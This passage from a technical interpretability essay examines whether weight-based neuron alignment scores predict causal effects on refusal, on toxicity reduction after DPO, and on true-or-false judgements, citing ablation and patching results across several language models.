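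A rough calculation suggests that the weakly aligned neurons could together matter more than the strongly aligned ones. If each of the 111 strongly aligned neurons has an absolute score of 0.1, the other 29,889 must have a mean absolute score of about 0.0125 to give the reported average. Assuming that all the write vectors are equally long and all the changes in activation are equally large, the strongly aligned neurons would add up to 11 and the others to 374 if every contribution had the same sign. That overstates the others' total, since the signed scores average close to zero. If the signs are random, contributions partly cancel, and the typical totals are about 1.1 for the strongly aligned neurons and 2.2 for the rest.

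Real changes in activation differ widely between neurons, and the strongly aligned neurons might dominate if theirs are unusually large. The published figures are compatible with their dominating or not.

Across sets of different sizes, the share of strongly aligned neurons doesn't predict how much replacing the set lowers refusal. On questions where the model made no remark about testing, with or without the intervention, replacing the top 1,000 neurons lowered refusal by only 0.1 percentage points, although this set had the highest share of strongly aligned neurons (0.60%). Replacing 30,000 neurons, of which only 0.37% were strongly aligned, lowered refusal by 10.1 points, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Replacing 30,000 matched random neurons left it at 54.5%. The number of strongly aligned neurons might predict the effect, since it rises from 6 to 111 between the two sets, but the number of weakly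 aligned neurons also rises, so these results can't show which matters.

The result for 1,000 neurons, which showed no effect, is also the closest the paper comes to testing a few strongly aligned neurons. It is a weak test because the six strongly aligned neurons may push in opposite directions, and because replacing an activation with its average changes little on tokens where the activation was already near that average.

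There is also some doubt about the refusal directions themselves, because Feng and colleagues didn't choose them by causal effect and state that they haven't validated each layer's direction separately. They take the recovery of refusals as evidence that the directions work as a group. Some of the 64 could account for the whole effect while others have no causal role, and in the layers without a causal direction, a high alignment score would not be evidence that a neuron contributes to refusal. When the team used the layer-44 direction throughout, the estimated shares were 35% and 55%, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of direction.

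The directions also come from the tokens just before the reasoning begins, while the intervention applies throughout the reasoning and the answer. A direction that separates refused from answered prompts at the start may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses several hundred words later. If so, the team probably underestimated how much of the effect is mediated by refusal directions in a broader sense.

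The 48% to 57% would be easier to interpret if the three-way comparison included a control in which the team restored an equally large part of the change along an unrelated direction. Putting part of the change back makes the intervention smaller, and a smaller intervention might affect refusal less whatever its direction. I doubt that the smaller size explains much of the result, since the part along r is probably a small fraction of the total change, but the control would take only one more set of runs.

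The same method could also answer the question about the 111 neurons. A researcher could put back only the strongly aligned neurons' share of the part along r, rather than the whole set's, and in a second run put back only the share of the other 29,889. If the first run restored most of the lost refusals, the alignment score would have correctly identified the neurons in this set that matter most for refusal. A list of top-scoring neurons would have missed most of the effect if the second run restored them instead.

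## Tests of aligned neurons in toxicity and truth judgements

A claim by Lee and colleagues about how training makes a model less abusive led researchers to compare a small set of aligned neurons with the rest of the network in this way, but for toxic language. A later study measured single neurons' effects on true-or-false judgements and came closer to testing whether weights can predict those effects.

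### The claim about toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish toxic online comments from harmless ones using GPT-2 medium's last-layer residual stream. The probe was 94% accurate, and they used its weight vector as a toxicity direction t. They then selected the 128 neurons whose write vectors had the highest cosine similarity with t. Several of the neurons they inspected promote swear words or insults.

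To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the last layer's state while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Subtracting the most aligned neuron's write vector lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting t itself lowered it to 0.245. But the researchers chose how much of the vector to subtract, so the result doesn't measure how much the neuron adds in ordinary use.

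Training with DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, while barely changing any of the weights. But Lee's team showed that average activation dropped for five of the top toxic neurons. They concluded that many tiny weight changes together shift the residual stream out of the region where toxic neurons activate. In Llama 2, which has gated MLPs, they found that the gates switch these neurons off. If the drop in activation explains most of the improvement, lowering the activations of the aligned neurons alone should reduce toxicity nearly as much as DPO does.

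### The share that runs through aligned neurons

Yang and colleagues took four models before DPO and set only the 256 most aligned neurons in each to their average activations after DPO.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
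| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Lee's explanation accounts for about a quarter of the toxicity reduction in the main model studied, and very little in two of the others. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, used ablation to estimate the share at 31.8%.

Yang's team also tried a stricter definition of a toxic neuron, requiring at least one toxic word among the ten that its write vector promotes most. Only 3 to 59 neurons per model qualified. They accounted for 19.7% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium and 2% or less in each of the other models. In Mistral, the 14 qualifying neurons accounted for 0.6%, compared with 16.5% for the 256, so most of the effect there seems to come from aligned neurons that don't meet the stricter definition.

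These shares are small, but so are the groups. In Llama and Mistral, 256 neurons are 0.06% of the total. The aligned neurons accounted for between 23 and almost 300 times as much of the reduction as they would if every neuron contributed equally. These ratios are weak evidence for the alignment score, because an equal split is a poor baseline when roughly half of all neurons moved towards toxicity and cancelled much of what the others did. The right comparison is the same patch on 256 random neurons from the same layers, which Yang's team don't report.

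#### A share of the change

The percentages measure what training changed, which can be very different from what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 along t before DPO and 0.9 afterwards, so patching it removes 0.1. Another neuron that adds 1.0 both before and after would get a share of zero, although ablating it might reduce toxicity considerably. The aligned neurons could therefore cause much of the toxic output even in Llama and Gemma, provided DPO changed them little.

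The description suggests that the patch holds each neuron at one average value. If so, it also erases the neuron's variation from token to token, much as mean ablation does. A neuron that fires only on the occasional insult would lose its role, whether or not DPO had changed it. On that reading, the tiny effects in Llama and Gemma would suggest that these neurons matter little to toxicity in general. But patching half the network barely reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text, which would be surprising if all those neurons had been held constant. The patch may instead have shifted each activation by its average change. Setting the same neurons to their average activations from before DPO would settle the matter, because training could not have caused any resulting drop in toxicity.

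### Four groups that make up half the network

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the reduction by selecting every neuron whose contribution along t fell after DPO (52% to 58% of the neurons in each model). They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the write vector points towards or away from t and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Then they patched one group after another. The table gives the share of DPO's reduction at each stage, calculated from the published toxicity scores.

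| Groups patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards t, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus away from t, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus towards t, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus away from t, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Together, the groups match or exceed DPO in two models and come close in the others. The totals can exceed 100% because the groups exclude all neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity.

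A search for neurons with high positive scores would miss half of these groups. Neurons pointing away from t matter because they can reduce toxicity by firing more or by having less negative activations. The order of patching also affects the shares, so the 3% for the first group patched in Llama doesn't mean that the group is unimportant. The number of neurons in a group doesn't determine its effect. Patching the roughly 61,000 neurons in Llama's first group lowered toxicity exactly as much as patching the 256 most aligned ones, and in Mistral, patching the 256 most aligned neurons lowered it far more than patching a group of about 71,000.

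The groups are less informative about alignment than they appear. Yang's team report that activations fell in neurons pointing towards t and rose in those pointing away, but the way they selected the neurons made this almost inevitable. The write vectors barely changed, so a neuron's contribution along t can fall only if its activation falls when its alignment score is positive or rises when the score is negative. Across all neurons, the correlation between alignment and change in activation was between 0.001 and 0.004, so a neuron's score was almost useless for predicting how training would change its activation.

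One editing experiment did not select neurons by the outcome. Without using the trained model, the team slightly adjusted the activations of about half the neurons, always in the direction that should lower the total along t. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, which suggests that the signs of many alignment scores can predict a joint effect even when the individual scores are tiny. A variant that chose the neurons with the smallest activations, instead of the highest cosines, makes this result harder to interpret. It worked somewhat less well in three models but better in GPT-2, even though the adjustments were proportional to the activations and so should have removed very little along t.

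#### Which toxicity direction?

In GPT-2 medium, the team also replaced t with three perpendicular directions that summarise the 128 most aligned write vectors. These correspond roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. The team found that 74.7% of all write vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, and decided that sorting neurons by three directions was impractical.

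Chance would produce the same figure. If each of three signs were a coin flip, at least one would differ from the others 75% of the time. So for a typical neuron, the sign of its alignment with one kind of toxicity doesn't predict its sign for another. The same could easily happen with neurons scored against several refusal directions, where a typical score is also close to zero.

### What carries over from toxicity to refusal

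Toxicity is a useful comparison for refusal because both are properties of text the model generates over many tokens. The finding that a short list of aligned neurons misses most of an effect also agrees with the refusal experiments on QwQ-32B, where weakly aligned neurons may have contributed more in total than strongly aligned ones.

We shouldn't assume the figures themselves apply to refusal, because they vary almost tenfold between four models trained on the same data. They may also depend on the training method. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO spreads small changes over many tokens and layers, while its own method concentrates them in deep layers at the toxic tokens. A method like that might work through far fewer neurons.

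Neurons also play different roles in toxic text and refusal. A neuron that promotes a swear word acts when the model writes that word. A model usually has to assess a request before it writes the first word of a refusal, and the neurons involved in that assessment may not promote refusal words. A closer equivalent of Yang's test would patch the most aligned neurons from a chat model into the same model before safety training, or the reverse, and count refusals of harmless requests.

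### One or two neurons behind a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues (October 2026) measured single neurons directly. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the city where a landmark stands. They recorded the difference between the average logit of words for "true" and the average logit of words for "false". They used only the pairs that each model judged correctly, which numbered 478 to 598 per model.

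They used only the weights to choose which units to test. Multiplying a write vector by the output matrix ranks words from most promoted to most suppressed, and they kept vectors with a word for truth or falsity at either end of the ranking. This is close to scoring alignment with the output embeddings of "true" and "false" instead of the refusal direction. Most of the 97 units they tested were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads and a few combinations of neurons.

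Much of the verdict depended on a core of one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the margin, summed over both statements, by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral.

Ahmad's team describe this as more than half of the total effect, which is generous. In Llama, the margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 4.11. Replacing every activation with the one from the partner statement would have reversed the verdict and moved the margin to −7.78, a drop of 15.56. The core neuron therefore accounted for 26% of the possible change, and the other models' cores accounted for 27% to 28%. These are still remarkably large shares for one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand.

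#### Similar labels, different effects

The labels weren't enough to identify these units. Many others with equally clear labels had almost no effect or worked against the correct verdict, and a few supported it weakly. The team had first noticed the core neurons because their activations separated true from false statements unusually well. The search by weights found them again, but it also found many others.

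For Qwen, a sample of labelled neurons was ranked by how closely their write vectors align with a true-versus-false direction. The two core neurons rank second and tenth. The first neuron opposes the verdict, the fourth has almost no effect, and the fifth opposes the verdict more strongly than any other neuron tested in that model. So some highly aligned neurons did have large effects, but alignment did not predict that half of those effects would have the wrong sign.

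This is consistent because a neuron that promotes the word "false" can help or hurt the model with the same write vector. It helps if it fires more on false statements and hurts if it fires more on true ones. The same applies to aligned refusal neurons, since a neuron can write towards refusal most strongly on requests that the model should answer.

### The dose scale and the linear law

The team then tested how the other units respond to disturbing the core. They used the dose scale described earlier, where a dose λ of 1 is the core neuron's own activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them.

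At each dose they measured a later unit's contribution to the verdict in two steps. They held the core at the chosen dose and recorded the margin. Then they also gave the later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with that statement's core adjusted to a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive figure means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

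E = b + γλ

Here b is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose, and γ measures how strongly it is coupled to the core. One neuron in Mistral has b = −0.39 and γ = −0.40.

| Dose to the core | Contribution from the formula | Measured contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (unchanged) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| 0 (midpoint) | −0.39 | – |
| −1 (partner's value) | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the normal model, this neuron works against the verdict, and its opposition shrinks to zero as the core's signal weakens. Its contribution therefore rises by 0.8 when the core is disabled, and someone who compared the model only before and after might call it a backup. Ahmad's team call it a counterweight, because disabling the core removed existing opposition and activated nothing new. They call a unit with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

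Of the 81 units that come after a core neuron, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The units were picked for their truth-related words, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio among neurons in general. But the result shows that counterweights can be common among neurons selected by their output words.

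The straight line is an approximation. When fitted to three doses, it predicted contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

Like the erasure described earlier, counterweights can make an ablated neuron look less important than its direct contribution suggests. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten later attention heads followed the law in a task about names, and all seven were counterweights. These results don't rule out true backups that stay inactive until another component fails.

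### Predicting the coupling from weights

Ahmad and colleagues could predict the strength of these couplings without running the model, which is the most encouraging result for weight-based measures. For each later neuron, they computed the cosine between the core's write vector and each of the neuron's two input ("read") vectors, and kept the larger absolute value. For the other kinds of unit, they used the corresponding input weights. They then compared the result with 2,000 random draws of units from the same layer to correct for the uneven geometry that makes raw cosines hard to interpret.

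| Model | Later units | Rank correlation with coupling strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 0.73 |

Randomly re-pairing the scores and couplings gave a correlation this high less than 1% of the time in every model. The same cosine also ranked the units by the size of their effect on the verdict in the *unmodified* model, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. A measure based on fixed weights therefore partly predicted causal importance in ordinary use, which is what we want the refusal score to do.

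Weight alignment predicted only the order of the effect sizes. It doesn't distinguish a unit that counteracts the core's effect from one that passes it on, and two units with the same cosine can have quite different couplings. It also doesn't cover effects that the core has by changing where attention heads attend. In GPT-2 small, where the later units were attention heads, only the weights that determine where a head attends were informative, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten heads.

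Alignment with a core neuron also doesn't indicate a causal effect when a unit can't receive that neuron's output. As a check, the team scored 16 such units, each in the same layer as a core neuron or an earlier one. Two of them were among the best aligned in the study. Thirteen of the 16 had weaker measured couplings than their cosines would have predicted for a later unit.

#### Two kinds of alignment

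Although both are cosines with a neuron's write vector, this measure and the refusal alignment score are different quantities. Let w be the write vector, a the activation, u a later neuron's read vector and r the refusal direction. Leaving normalisation aside, the two corresponding dot products give

input to the later neuron: a(w · u)

contribution along the refusal direction: a(w · r)

The vector u is a set of weights through which a component takes its input, so w · u is the strength of an actual connection. But r is a difference between average states, and there may not be any component that takes its input exactly along it, so w · r may not be the strength of any connection.

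Suppose a neuron with activation a has a unit-length output weight vector w = 0.2r + 0.98h, where r is the refusal direction and h is a harmfulness direction perpendicular to r. A later neuron that reads along r receives 0.2a from it, and one that reads along h receives 0.98a. The alignment score of 0.2 measures only the weaker connection, even if the neuron that reads along h then triggers a refusal.

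The write-to-read cosine also needs no prompts, so it avoids the circularity of a neuron's own output helping to form r. But it doesn't measure behaviour. A strong connection to a later neuron matters for refusal only if that neuron activates on the relevant requests and its own output affects refusal. Ahmad's team addressed much of this beforehand by finding the core through experiments and choosing later units that write truth-related words. Hundreds of thousands of other neurons can read from the core, and many of those connections presumably have no effect, as in the studies of interference weights. So the method ranks the likely partners of a neuron already known to matter, but it hasn't been shown to find such a neuron.

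### From one word to a refusal

The concentration of the true-or-false verdict in one or two neurons is the result least likely to carry over to refusal, because the verdict is a simpler behaviour. The model chooses between two kinds of word at one position, and each statement is paired with one that differs in a single fact. Refusals can open in many ways and develop over several sentences, and a reply that opens like a refusal may still go on to answer. The evidence so far suggests that the refusal signal is spread over many layers and components, whereas narrow tasks such as subject–verb agreement have tended to involve smaller circuits.

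The unreliable signs should carry over, because they come from the way gated neurons work and don't depend on the task.

Write-to-read alignment seems worth trying on refusal, since the arithmetic of a direct connection is the same for every task. A researcher could take a neuron with a measured effect on refusal, rank later neurons by the cosine between its write vector and their read vectors, and test whether the top-ranked neurons respond most when the first neuron's activation changes. Ahmad's team conjecture that counterweights also explain why refusal partly recovers after researchers remove the refusal direction, but they have tested only truth judgements and the task with names.

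An easier first step would be to ask a model whether a request is harmful and allow only a yes or no answer. This would keep the single-word answer and the matched pairs. However, it would measure the model's judgement of harm, which Zhao and colleagues found does not always match its decision to refuse.
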